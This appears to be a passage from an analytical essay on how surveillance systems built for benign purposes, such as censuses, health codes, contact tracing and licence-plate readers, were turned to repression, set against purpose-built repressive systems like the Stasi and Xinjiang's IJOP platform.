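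People close to the army and police payroll disagree about what happened to it. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technology officers said they believed the American government had taken the servers out of the country. Thompson's *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* treats the question as settled because sources with direct knowledge had confirmed that the Taliban had reached databases of personal information. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* drew the opposite conclusion from the Human Rights Watch findings. Both could be right if the Taliban got into some systems and not others.

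The Taliban were killing former members of the security forces anyway. Human Rights Watch documented 47 killings or enforced disappearances in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule. The former commander also saw fighters at checkpoints comparing travellers with lists of names and photographs. Those lists could have come from a payroll database or from paper files in a captured barracks.

Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017, before the Taliban took power, that its fighters had scanned bus passengers and executed those they identified as members of the security forces. Some Afghans therefore hid their profession when they registered for the new identity card. Five of the six judges did so, and a former deputy commander registered as a farmer. It was harder for people to protect themselves in a payroll database, because its purpose was to record who employed them.

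### Myanmar's cameras and its new database

On 14 December 2020, authorities under Myanmar's elected government switched on 335 cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw. The cameras, from the Chinese company Huawei, scanned faces and number plates and alerted officials to anyone on a wanted list, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The system cost about $2.9 million. Its chief adviser said it would recognise anyone with a criminal history who entered the city, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition CCTV system goes live in Myanmar, prepared in India*.

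Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. That month it suspended the legal protection against surveillance without a warrant, as Privacy International notes in *Myanmar suspends rights protections and rolls out "Safe City" camera surveillance system*. The army already had some control over the police, because the constitution let its commander choose the minister in charge of them. But the coup removed the elected politicians and the legal rules that might have limited what the police did with the cameras.

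The junta then expanded the network. By July 2022, local authorities had started camera projects for at least five cities, according to people involved (The Japan Times, 2022). ID Tech reported that the elected government had already installed or planned cameras in five cities, so the junta inherited plans and suppliers as well as equipment.

Reports of how the cameras have been used give little detail. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, told the UN of allegations that the authorities had used cameras to pick out members of ethnic minorities by their clothing, then held them for weeks without charge. It did not identify any of the detainees. It was reasonable to fear that police would use the cameras to trace protesters, since the equipment could do it and the junta was shooting demonstrators. But there is still no well-documented arrest that depended on the cameras in Naypyidaw.

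The evidence is much better for a system the junta built itself. Myanmar's population records were on paper, in scattered archives full of errors and duplicates. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes how the immigration ministry began entering them into a national database in 2022, covering what it said were 52 million citizens. The database marks people the regime wants to arrest. Officials have checked travellers against it at passport offices and airports since at least 2023, and police began doing so at highway checkpoints in March 2025. Between 7 March and 21 May, police in Mandalay Region arrested 1,657 people this way, or about 22 a day. They included alleged deserters and people the police described as common criminals.

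Human Rights Myanmar says the software, usually called the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System, can identify people from their faces alone. But Frontier Myanmar's sources said officials were checking people's details against the database by hand. The checks were also patchy. On one bus, police picked out only young passengers from regions where the resistance was strong. A teacher who had joined the strike against the junta paid a broker about $16 to look up his entry and learned that it didn't mention the strike.

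More recent accounts suggest wider use. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026), analysts at the digital-rights group Access Now, write in *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* that the junta has merged identity, phone, bank and census records and reportedly scans irises at some checkpoints. They concede that the system's full effect is hard to measure. Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) reports an opposition group's claim that the junta is using the system to target 50,000 people. By mid-2026, ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* linked a rise in targeted arrests to the army's greater ability to monitor people. These accounts leave little doubt that the system leads to arrests, though the larger figures come from the junta's opponents.

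The old paper records therefore seem to have mattered more than the new cameras. The records gave the junta names and identity numbers for most of the population, but its officials still had to type in this information, connect it to wanted lists and equip the checkpoints.

### Intruders in Greek and American phone networks

Phone companies must be able to wiretap a line when a court orders it. Most people would probably accept that purpose, but the wiretapping system is already a surveillance tool, so an intruder has less to adapt than someone who steals a pension register.

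In Greece, unknown intruders used the interception function in Vodafone's mobile network from about the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005. They listened to about a hundred phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers, and people at the defence and foreign ministries. The function had come with Vodafone's equipment and left the company exposed even though Vodafone didn't use it and had not yet bought the software needed to manage lawful wiretaps.

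Vodafone removed the intruders' software soon after learning of it, which made the intruders harder to trace. The government told the public in February 2006. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence. The eavesdroppers clearly had access to the conversations of people running the country, but what they did with those conversations has never become public.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in 2024, were much larger. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom American officials link to the Chinese government, which has denied involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had entered several phone companies and stolen customers' call records. The agencies said the hackers had also intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information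 about wiretaps that American courts had ordered. The White House later said nine American companies had been affected.

Phone companies keep call records for billing and to run their networks, but the records also show who talks to whom, which could help a foreign intelligence service find an official's sources or friends. Information about court-ordered wiretaps could reveal which suspected spies the FBI is watching, and so help them escape. That concern is reasonable, but American officials have not publicly described a case of this happening.

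### What the successors could not have done alone

The intruders benefit most clearly from existing systems. A foreign intelligence service can try to hack one politician's phone at a time, but it can't set up its own phone company and persuade millions of Americans to use it. However, the intruders' known targets were mostly powerful people, and the documented harm was espionage, which is very different from the mass arrests that critics of systems built for benign ends usually have in mind.

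At roadblocks in Rwanda, guards used the ethnic labels on identity cards to catch some people who would otherwise have passed. Survivors who used false cards are evidence of this, but their stories can't show how many such people there were, because those whose false cards failed rarely lived to describe it. The number may be smaller than it seems, since guards without labels to read would probably have relied more on faces and questions about people's home villages.

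Myanmar is a rare case in which we can measure how long a junta takes to build a surveillance system it didn't inherit. Checks began at airports about two years after the coup and on highways after about four. If the elected government had already organised the population records, police could have screened travellers in the first weeks, when hundreds of thousands of people were protesting or on strike. But the army didn't wait for a database before killing and arresting people. Over five years it killed at least 7,761 people and arrested more than 30,000 for political reasons, according to the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners count cited by Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok. The earlier illustration assumed that a government does no harm of this kind until it can monitor people. That was plainly false in Myanmar, so an existing database would have added less harm than the length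 of the delay suggests.

The evidence of a gain is weakest for Afghanistan, partly because the Taliban have had little reason to explain how they find people. The American government may have removed the payroll servers, undoing years of work in days, but former officials still couldn't be sure that it had. A year after the takeover, tens of thousands of Afghans were in hiding and afraid that the databases would be used to find them, according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*. One of them, Sadaf, was moving between relatives and friends and never stayed more than two weeks with any of them.

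## Systems turned to new uses by the government in office

The Afghans who went into hiding in 2021 feared what a new government would do with the old one's records, but a government can also turn its own records against people. Franklin Roosevelt was president both when Japanese Americans answered the 1940 census and when officials used the answers to plan their removal from the West Coast. Courts, newspapers and voters may still be able to stop such misuse, though they often don't. Public anger forced officials in Singapore and in one Chinese city to back down within weeks, while the police in Moscow have carried on.

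### The 1940 census and Japanese Americans

The 1940 census recorded everyone's race, and "Japanese" was one of the categories. Two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released the first of several special tabulations of people of Japanese ancestry, according to Seltzer and Anderson. In January 1942 it gave the military authorities on the West Coast counts for each census tract, an area of a few thousand residents. In late February, after Roosevelt had signed the order that let the army remove people from military areas, the bureau sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to help with the removal and internment. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

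None of these tables and maps contained a name. The tract counts and block maps were mesodata (small-area statistics), not microdata, which identify individuals. Seltzer and Anderson separate both from macrodata, totals for large areas such as states and big cities, which are more useful for policy or propaganda than for an operation on the ground. The line between macrodata and mesodata depends on how someone wants to use the figures. Soldiers can use a count for one small village to decide where to go, but a count for Los Angeles is little use to them until someone breaks it down by tract or block.

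Mesodata were enough in 1942 because the army removed people one district at a time, ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry there to report. It needed to know how many people to expect and where they lived, more than who they were. The FBI did need the names of the community leaders it arrested in the days after Pearl Harbor, and it took them from lists of suspects it had drawn up in advance for that purpose. The census helped with the mass removal that followed. The army could probably have managed without the block maps, since most people obeyed the posted orders, but the maps made it easier to plan the transport and the camps.

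For decades people argued about whether the Census Bureau had also released names. The bureau denied it, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence to the contrary, but in 2007 they presented documents showing that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury, which then ran the Secret Service, asked the bureau about people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and within about a week the bureau sent it the names and addresses of 79 of them. This was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war. The army had removed people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast more than a year earlier, so the documents do not show that soldiers used names from the census to round them up.

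The bureau's leaders did more than follow orders. Before Congress had begun to consider suspending confidentiality, the director, J. C. Capt, indicated he was willing to let defence officials check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans. Capt and Dedrick also backed a national population register for military and statistical use, which the government never set up. Seltzer and Anderson compared them with officials in other countries, including Lentz in the Netherlands, and concluded that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism had usually mattered more than ideology. If so, a statistical office can help bigots even if most of its staff don't share their prejudice.

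The bureau did most of this work in the open and distributed its tabulations widely. Publicity did not protect anyone, because the public broadly supported the removal and the other branches of government went along with it. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had refused to leave his home. It also ruled that month that the government could not go on holding loyal citizens, a day after the army announced it would let people return to the coast. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

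### Face recognition in the Moscow metro

Sfera compares the faces of people in Moscow metro stations with lists of people the police want. It is separate from the metro's payment system, although Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* describes a single system "for payments and security". The city's transport department calls Sfera a video analytics system, and the detentions linked to it involved police watch lists, not passengers' payment records. Its stated purpose was to catch criminals, which most passengers could probably have accepted. *Russia: Broad Facial Recognition Use Undermines Rights* notes that, by the authorities' count, face recognition in the metro detected 221 people on a list of wanted criminal suspects in a single month.

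After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian police began using face recognition to detain people who had not yet done anything. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, counted at least 141 people detained in this way that year. Police held them on public holidays and other days when the authorities expected protests, whether or not anyone had planned one. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* lists 37 people detained on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia Day, 12 June, together more than half of the known cases.

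The evidence linking the detentions to face recognition is mainly what officers told the people they stopped. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* includes interviews with 29 people detained in metro stations. All but one said they had understood from the police that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera by name. This is strong evidence that police used the technology this way, although it doesn't show that Sfera led to all 141 detentions.

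Police told some detainees that an earlier protest case had put them on the wanted list, but others had no such record. Ivanov, a journalist at the news outlet SOTA, said he had no criminal record and had not been to a recent protest, and the officers who held him did not know why the system had flagged him. SOTA later recognised the photograph. According to IPI's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*, it came from a post on SOTA's Telegram channel about his release after an earlier arrest while he was covering an anti-war demonstration.

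Most people detained on Russia Day were released within hours. Their detention was much less harmful than a prison sentence, but it was enough to keep them away from a protest. The cameras let police wait for people to come to them. Going to known activists' homes instead would have taken more officers, with a good chance of finding nobody in.

No Russian institution has made the police stop. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police had traced with face recognition after a one-man protest in the metro. Russia, which had left the Council of Europe the year before, ignored the judgment. The main limit on the practice has been technical. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI, though that is still about a million cameras.

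### Health codes in Henan

Unlike Sfera's alerts, China's pandemic health codes mostly did not need police officers to act on them, because staff at stations, shops and offices already checked the codes at the door and could turn people away. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code according to their risk of infection. A person with a red code could not travel and might have to go into quarantine.

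In the spring of 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from around the country travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June, many found on arrival that their health codes had turned red, although they had tested negative and people travelling with them for other reasons still had green codes. Infection could not explain the red codes, because some depositors also received them after staying at home and scanning a picture of a Zhengzhou code.

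Zhengzhou's Communist Party disciplinary body investigated and reported on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had scanned a code in the city and 871 elsewhere. It punished five officials and removed the most senior from his posts. National health officials said nobody could change a person's code for any reason other than disease control.

The retreat was quick partly because the misuse was easy to see. Every depositor had the evidence on a phone and could compare it with other people's, whereas a person on a secret watch list may never find out. The national government also had a reason to disown the misuse, because it relied on public trust in the codes. It did not become more tolerant of the protest itself. When a large crowd gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch on 10 July, men in plain clothes beat demonstrators while the police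 looked on and then cleared the street. The authorities announced the first repayments the next day.

The case supports the argument about benign systems in one respect. Zhengzhou's officials could confine more than a thousand people, including people in other provinces, without sending anyone to arrest them. They could not have done that with secret police files, because supermarkets did not check those at the door as they did health codes.

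### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app exchanged Bluetooth signals with other phones, and people could later carry a token instead. If someone tested positive, health officials could see who had been nearby. Ministers told the public that the data were only for contact tracing. Nearly 80% of residents had signed up by the end of the year, partly because the government planned to require the app or token for entry to many public places.

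On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Singapore's Parliament that the police could obtain data from TraceTogether, the country's contact-tracing system, for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already let the police demand almost any data they needed for an investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had earlier assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing, said he had not thought of the code at the time. He also disclosed that police had already used the power once to obtain TraceTogether data, in a murder case.

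The government apologised for the mistake but argued that the police should not have to ignore data that could help solve a very serious crime. In February Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made other uses a crime. Singapore stopped using the system in 2023 and deleted most of the data.

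Few people would call the murder investigation persecution, and the new law left the police with less access than before. The people harmed were those who had signed up because of a promise that was not true. This is a clear example of Koops's function creep, except that the creep had happened before anyone collected the data. Ministers had described the system's purpose as narrow, but the law governing it had been broad from the beginning.

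### How immigration officers reached the plate readers

American police departments bought licence-plate readers mainly to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people, although British engineers first developed the technology in the 1970s for terrorism investigations. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, was founded in 2017 and now has more than 100,000 cameras in the country, according to *What We Know*, an analysis by Seets (2026) for the Pew Research Center. Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than a million investigations in 2025.

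Each camera photographs every car that passes, and software reads the plate and notes features such as the colour, a roof rack or a broken window. The records go into a central database. Each police department controls its own cameras and decides whether to share their records with particular agencies, the rest of its state or the whole country. Because of this sharing, one officer can search thousands of departments' records at once. The sharing, more than any change to the cameras, is how a system that towns had bought to catch car thieves came to be used in a national deportation campaign.

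In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching Flock's camera database on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that finds and deports people. ICE had no contract with Flock. The article drew on records of more than 4,000 searches that police had run for federal agencies or that possibly concerned immigration, so the number of actual immigration searches was probably smaller.

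Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights then asked police departments in their state for their search logs. Washington is one of several "sanctuary" states, which limit local police help with deportations, and its Keep Washington Working law bars departments from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. The center's report, *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), describes three ways federal agents got the data anyway. At least eight departments had agreed to share their records directly with the Border Patrol at some point that year. The Border Patrol also searched the records of at least ten departments that had not explicitly agreed to it. Finally, some local officers ran searches for federal agents, which police in any state could do if they had access to Washington's cameras.

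It is still unclear how the Border Patrol reached the ten departments that had not agreed. Flock may have given it access to the whole network, or the departments may have shared their records nationally without realising what that meant, since sharing took only one tick in a settings box. Several records officers did not know how to find the logs when researchers asked for them. In California, which forbids police to send plate data out of state, the attorney general warned 20 departments that outside agencies could search their systems. He told NPR (2025) that most departments seemed surprised.

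Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said of data sharing, "It is a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." The company later admitted that it had run a pilot programme with federal agencies and had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information" about it. It ended the pilot and put federal agencies in a separate category, so that a department sharing its records nationally would no longer share them with those agencies by default.

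That did not affect searches by local police on ICE's behalf. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported an estimate from Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that ICE had obtained thousands of searches this way. Flock requires officers to give a reason for each search, but Marlow had seen "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL" entered as reasons. About three dozen members of Congress had written to ICE's acting director in October to object.

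Police can also help ICE without searching for anyone. Flock's cameras commonly compare each plate with lists of wanted vehicles from the FBI, and one of those lists targets immigrants for ICE, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). An officer in a town that uses the list could get an alert about a passing driver nobody in the town had chosen to look for.

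### The case for sharing the data

Supporters of sharing argue that ICE is enforcing laws Congress passed, and that police agencies have always helped each other find people. More than 2,300 jurisdictions have signed agreements to cooperate with ICE, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). A Florida state trooper told the newspaper that if ICE officers could show him a warrant for someone's arrest or deportation, he would look up where and when that person usually drove so they could plan where to stop the car. He said he had to enter a case number and a reason for every search.

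A planned stop of one known driver may well be safer and less intrusive than a workplace raid, where officers are likely to question many people they have no reason to suspect. The argument is strongest where voters chose the officials who signed the agreement with ICE, and weaker where the trooper searches cameras in a state that has decided not to help. The warrant is also less of a safeguard than it sounds, because ICE officials, not judges, usually issue immigration warrants.

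ICE would have some of this benefit without Flock. In the company's defence, a spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that Flock was the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. This implies that the department can already buy plate data from Flock's competitors. ICE and other federal agencies had also searched Washington state's driver and vehicle database thousands of times before the state suspended access for fourteen agencies, and some of those searches led to immigration arrests. Flock's cameras give ICE whatever a larger network adds to those sources, and nobody outside the government can measure that.

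### Stalking, and Flock's new rules

The clearest abuses have been unrelated to national policy. By August 2026, *The Washington Post* had found nearly 50 cases of police officers accused of using Flock Safety's licence plate cameras for unauthorised purposes, many of them to follow current or former partners. That month, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees for improper use that it had discovered with an optional audit tool. Ian Adams, a criminologist quoted by Rankin and Lauer (2026), said anyone with police experience could have predicted such searches, because officers had misused older databases in the same way.

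Flock announced in August that it would make several safeguards compulsory by 1 January 2027. Officers will have to enter a case number from their department's records before each search, though they can override this in an emergency. Software will look for abnormal searches and lock out the user until someone reviews them. Departments will be able to refuse outside searches for certain offences, including immigration. Flock is also cutting the standard period for keeping records from 30 days to seven, except for evidence in a case.

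These changes should deter an officer who wants to follow an ex-partner, since inventing a case number leaves evidence of the lie. They will do less to prevent immigration searches by officers who have a real case number and a supervisor's approval. Keeping records for less time limits how far back anyone can search, but it doesn't affect live alerts from a list of wanted vehicles. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police officers, not judges, would still decide whom to search for. The ACLU thought only the shorter storage period might be an improvement.

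Local governments have gone further than the company. More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or turned off their cameras between January and August 2026, according to a tracker from DeFlock, a group that opposes the cameras (cited by Rankin and Lauer). Some members of Congress have proposed tighter rules for plate readers, and others want to ban them.

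### What American courts have decided about plate readers

Federal judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search the records. In January 2026, a judge in Norfolk, Virginia, ruled that the city's Flock cameras did not invade residents' privacy, but warned that such surveillance could "become too intrusive" as it expanded (WHRO, 2026). The residents who had sued appealed, and civil-liberties groups filed a brief supporting them in April (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*).

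In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches that obtain phones' past locations from technology companies. On 1 October Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, applied that reasoning to license plate readers and threw out evidence in a drug-trafficking case. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, calls her ruling one of the first by a federal court that a search of stored plate records can violate the Constitution.

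A deputy in the case had looked up a passing car for no apparent reason except that it had a California plate. That single search returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Under Flock's new seven-day limit, it would have returned about a dozen sightings if they were evenly spread.

In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to follow Hill. Lewis relied on an older principle that people driving on public roads cannot expect their movements to be private (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He said the cameras provided only snapshots of a car at particular moments, and that a court should not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in the future. Flock says most courts have agreed with that view and expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's ruling.

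The two judges disagreed partly about when to act. Hill thought the Constitution's limits should apply to a growing network before its coverage is complete, while Lewis thought a judge can rule only on the cameras that exist. Lewis's approach is more usual for a court, but it is poorly suited to the argument about benign systems, because that argument is about what will already be in place when someone worse takes control.

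Even a Supreme Court decision in Hill's favour might not help many immigrants. Her remedy was to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that this remedy generally does not apply in deportation hearings, which are civil cases. ICE could therefore often deport a person it had found through an illegal search.

### Linking tax, health and benefit records

The federal government has also been combining records it already held. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other, citing the need to prevent waste and fraud. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, agreed to help ICE confirm the addresses of people it wanted to deport. Many immigrants without legal status pay income tax, and the IRS had long encouraged them to file by assuring them that their returns were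 confidential.

ICE asked the IRS about roughly 1.28 million people that summer, and the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000, fewer than 4%. Combining two large databases can therefore produce much less than their size suggests if their details do not match. Still, ICE's officers would have needed a very long time to find 47,000 current addresses by themselves.

Tax law allows the IRS to give other agencies some information for criminal investigations, but deportation is usually a civil matter. The government said ICE was investigating crimes, such as staying in the country after a final order to leave. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked further sharing under the policy, finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. In a separate case in February 2026, an appeals court refused to block the agreement itself.

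Records from Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, led to a similar dispute. In June 2025 health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security records on people enrolled in several states, and twenty states sued. A federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, first barred ICE from using the states' data. In December he ruled that federal law allowed immigration officers to have basic details, such as addresses, but he kept the ban on more sensitive health information. The Agriculture Department meanwhile demanded that states hand over food-aid recipients' names and Social Security numbers, and another judge stopped it from penalising the states that had sued.

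These tax and health records are closer to the benign end of the range than plate readers are, since people sign up for health insurance to get medical care, not to help the police. They are also harder to avoid. A driver can in theory take another road, but an immigrant can stay out of the databases only by breaking the law or going without treatment. Agencies do waste money and miss fraud when they can't compare records. This is the government's best argument for sharing them, but it doesn't explain why a system for detecting fraud should send home addresses to ICE.

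### Lawful use and abuse

Legality is an unreliable test of abuse. An officer who uses plate readers to stalk an ex-partner abuses the system and breaks the law, as did the officials in Zhengzhou who turned depositors' codes red. But the Supreme Court allowed the removal of Japanese Americans, which is now almost universally regarded as an injustice, and the release of the 79 names was also legal. A police officer in Washington state who looks up a plate for ICE, meanwhile, may break a state law while helping to carry out a lawful deportation.

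A better test is whether officials use a system against people because of their ancestry, beliefs or peaceful politics, and whether those people have a fair chance to contest it. The removal of Japanese Americans and the detentions in the Moscow metro clearly fail this test, while Singapore's murder investigation passes. Most immigration searches fall in between, because they target people for breaking a law and most of those people can argue their case before an immigration judge, but few will learn that a camera in a sanctuary state helped ICE find them.

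Some searches are hard to classify even when the facts are fairly well known. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and that officers only wanted to get her to a hospital. The logged reason was "had an abortion, search for female", and later reporting showed that officials had considered charging her. They may have had both motives. If the logged reason had been "investigation", as it often is, nobody outside the sheriff's office would have known to question the search.

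### Which changes officials reversed

| System | How the new use became known | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| US census, 1941–43 | The bureau published its tables; researchers found the release of names 64 years later | Nothing during the removal |
| Moscow metro cameras | Police told the people they detained | Nothing inside Russia |
| Henan health codes | Depositors saw their own codes turn red | Public anger, then punishment of five officials |
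| Singapore contact tracing | A minister told Parliament | A law passed within a month |
| Flock plate readers | Journalists and researchers obtained search logs | Cancelled contracts, state laws and new company rules; courts are divided |
| US tax and health records | A published order, press reports and lawsuits | Court orders, some of them partial |

Openness helped in most of these cases but was not enough. The Census Bureau was the most open about its tables, and nobody stopped it. The number of people who could imagine themselves as the next target seems to have mattered more. Nearly everyone in China had a health code and most people in Singapore used TraceTogether, so a new use that affected a few people alarmed millions. Almost every American adult drives, which may be why opposition to Flock has come from both parties. The census also covered everyone, but in 1942 officials were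 using only one answer to one question, and most Americans had given a different answer.

Wide coverage makes systems built for benign ends very useful to a persecutor, but it also made the governments in Henan and Singapore back down. Neither government, however, was trying to persecute an unpopular minority with the support of everyone else.

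## Systems built for repression

People who think systems built for repression are more dangerous can argue that officials who misuse a welfare register may have to explain themselves, while those who run a repressive system are more likely to get into trouble for using it too little. In 2022 the Communist Party's disciplinary body in Zhengzhou punished five officials for turning bank depositors' health codes red. In Xinjiang, by contrast, a police app scores officials on how well they complete the investigations it assigns, many of which end in detention.

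A repressive system also starts with a list of targets, officers trained to pursue them and superiors who want results, all of which Moscow's fare gates lack. The danger it poses doesn't depend on a worse government taking power later. And if a determined regime can build such a system quickly, keeping civil records out of its hands achieves little. The time needed seems to vary widely. East Germany's secret police took decades to reach full size, while Xinjiang's police had their new platform working in about a year.

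### The Stasi's forty years of growth

East Germany set up its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, in February 1950. It had a few thousand staff in its first years and about 91,000 by 1989, or one for every 180 residents. Its surviving files, most of them on paper, take up about 111 kilometres of shelves.

Even a staff of that size couldn't follow many people in person. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of about 17 agents per suspect, the entire Stasi could have followed some 5,400 people in a country of more than 16 million. The Stasi therefore relied on informers, who made up more than 1% of the population in the 1980s. These ordinary people kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Stasi officers had to recruit them, meet them and write up what they said, so watching another factory always took more people.

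East Germany's rulers, like Myanmar's army in 2021, used deadly force before they could watch people closely. In June 1953, when the Stasi was three years old, workers rose against the government in hundreds of towns. The Stasi had not foreseen the uprising, and Soviet tanks put it down. Surveillance was later not enough to keep the regime in power. Mass protests brought the government down in 1989, when the Stasi was close to its largest ever size.

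### What informers did to trust and incomes

Some of the harm outlasted the regime. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared parts of East Germany with more informers to parts with fewer. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poorer or more hostile to the government. The economists therefore used features of the Stasi's administration that affected the number of informers, and compared areas on either side of administrative borders, much as Heldring did with Prussia.

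They found that more spying lowered trust in other people and in institutions, and that this lasted long after German reunification in 1990. It also led to lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. People from heavily watched counties stayed unemployed for longer, according to *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from ZEW, the German research institute where Siegloch worked.

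One plausible reason is that informers were often friends or colleagues. People who have learned to distrust those around them may find it harder to borrow money, hire staff or start a business. If so, cameras and databases may do less damage of this kind, because they don't require anyone to betray a friend or colleague.

These estimates measure only the difference between more spying and less, so they leave out any harm the Stasi did equally everywhere. They are still rare evidence of how additional surveillance harms people under the same government, which a count of arrests alone would not show.

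### From contract to mass detention in Xinjiang

In March 2016, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to collect data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. One of its subsidiaries supplied the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018). Xinjiang's police began posting procurement notices for the platform in August 2016, the month Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary. By February 2017, at least one county was training officials to use the platform's app.

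The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's secret *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports the platform's results four months later, for the week of 19 to 25 June. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. Only ten months after the first procurement notices, they had locked up about two-thirds of the people on the list.

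The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the briefing in 2019 along with other leaked papers. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, said they matched every official template he had seen.

The briefing also lists 5,508 people whom officials could not detain for the time being. Some of those flagged had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some identity papers belonged to people who had died. Out-of-date addresses had troubled the Germans in the Netherlands too, so building a system for repression does not by itself fix bad records.

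Intent and trained staff made a clearer difference in how quickly officials acted. Officials were supposed to follow up the platform's leads the same day, and some checkpoints received its warnings in real time. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes a man, whom it calls Alim, who had spent several weeks in police detention. About a week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police took him to a station. They told him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, the officer said yes.

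It is less clear how many of the detentions the platform caused. Human Rights Watch estimates that the authorities began sending people to political education centres around April 2016, before the procurement notices appeared. ICIJ cites reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of adults. Police had to fill that quota with or without names from the platform, so in those villages it may have affected who was sent to the camps more than how many people were sent.

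### Simple rules and a lot of labour

ICIJ describes the platform as powered by artificial intelligence, and Mulvenon said it replaced human judgment. Human Rights Watch described it more modestly after a German security firm reverse-engineered a copy of the police app. Much of the system, it wrote, "appears to function as simple conditional statements". Under one rule, officers should investigate if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner.

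Another leaked briefing, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), reports that 4,122 people had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card. A spreadsheet of the account records would have been enough to find them.

Human Rights Watch could not log in to the app or examine the central system, so it left open whether more advanced analysis went on there. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) are less cautious in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, writing that simple rules, not machine learning, determined detentions. The evidence supports this claim for many of the alerts, but perhaps not all. Machine learning was certainly useful for recognising faces at checkpoints.

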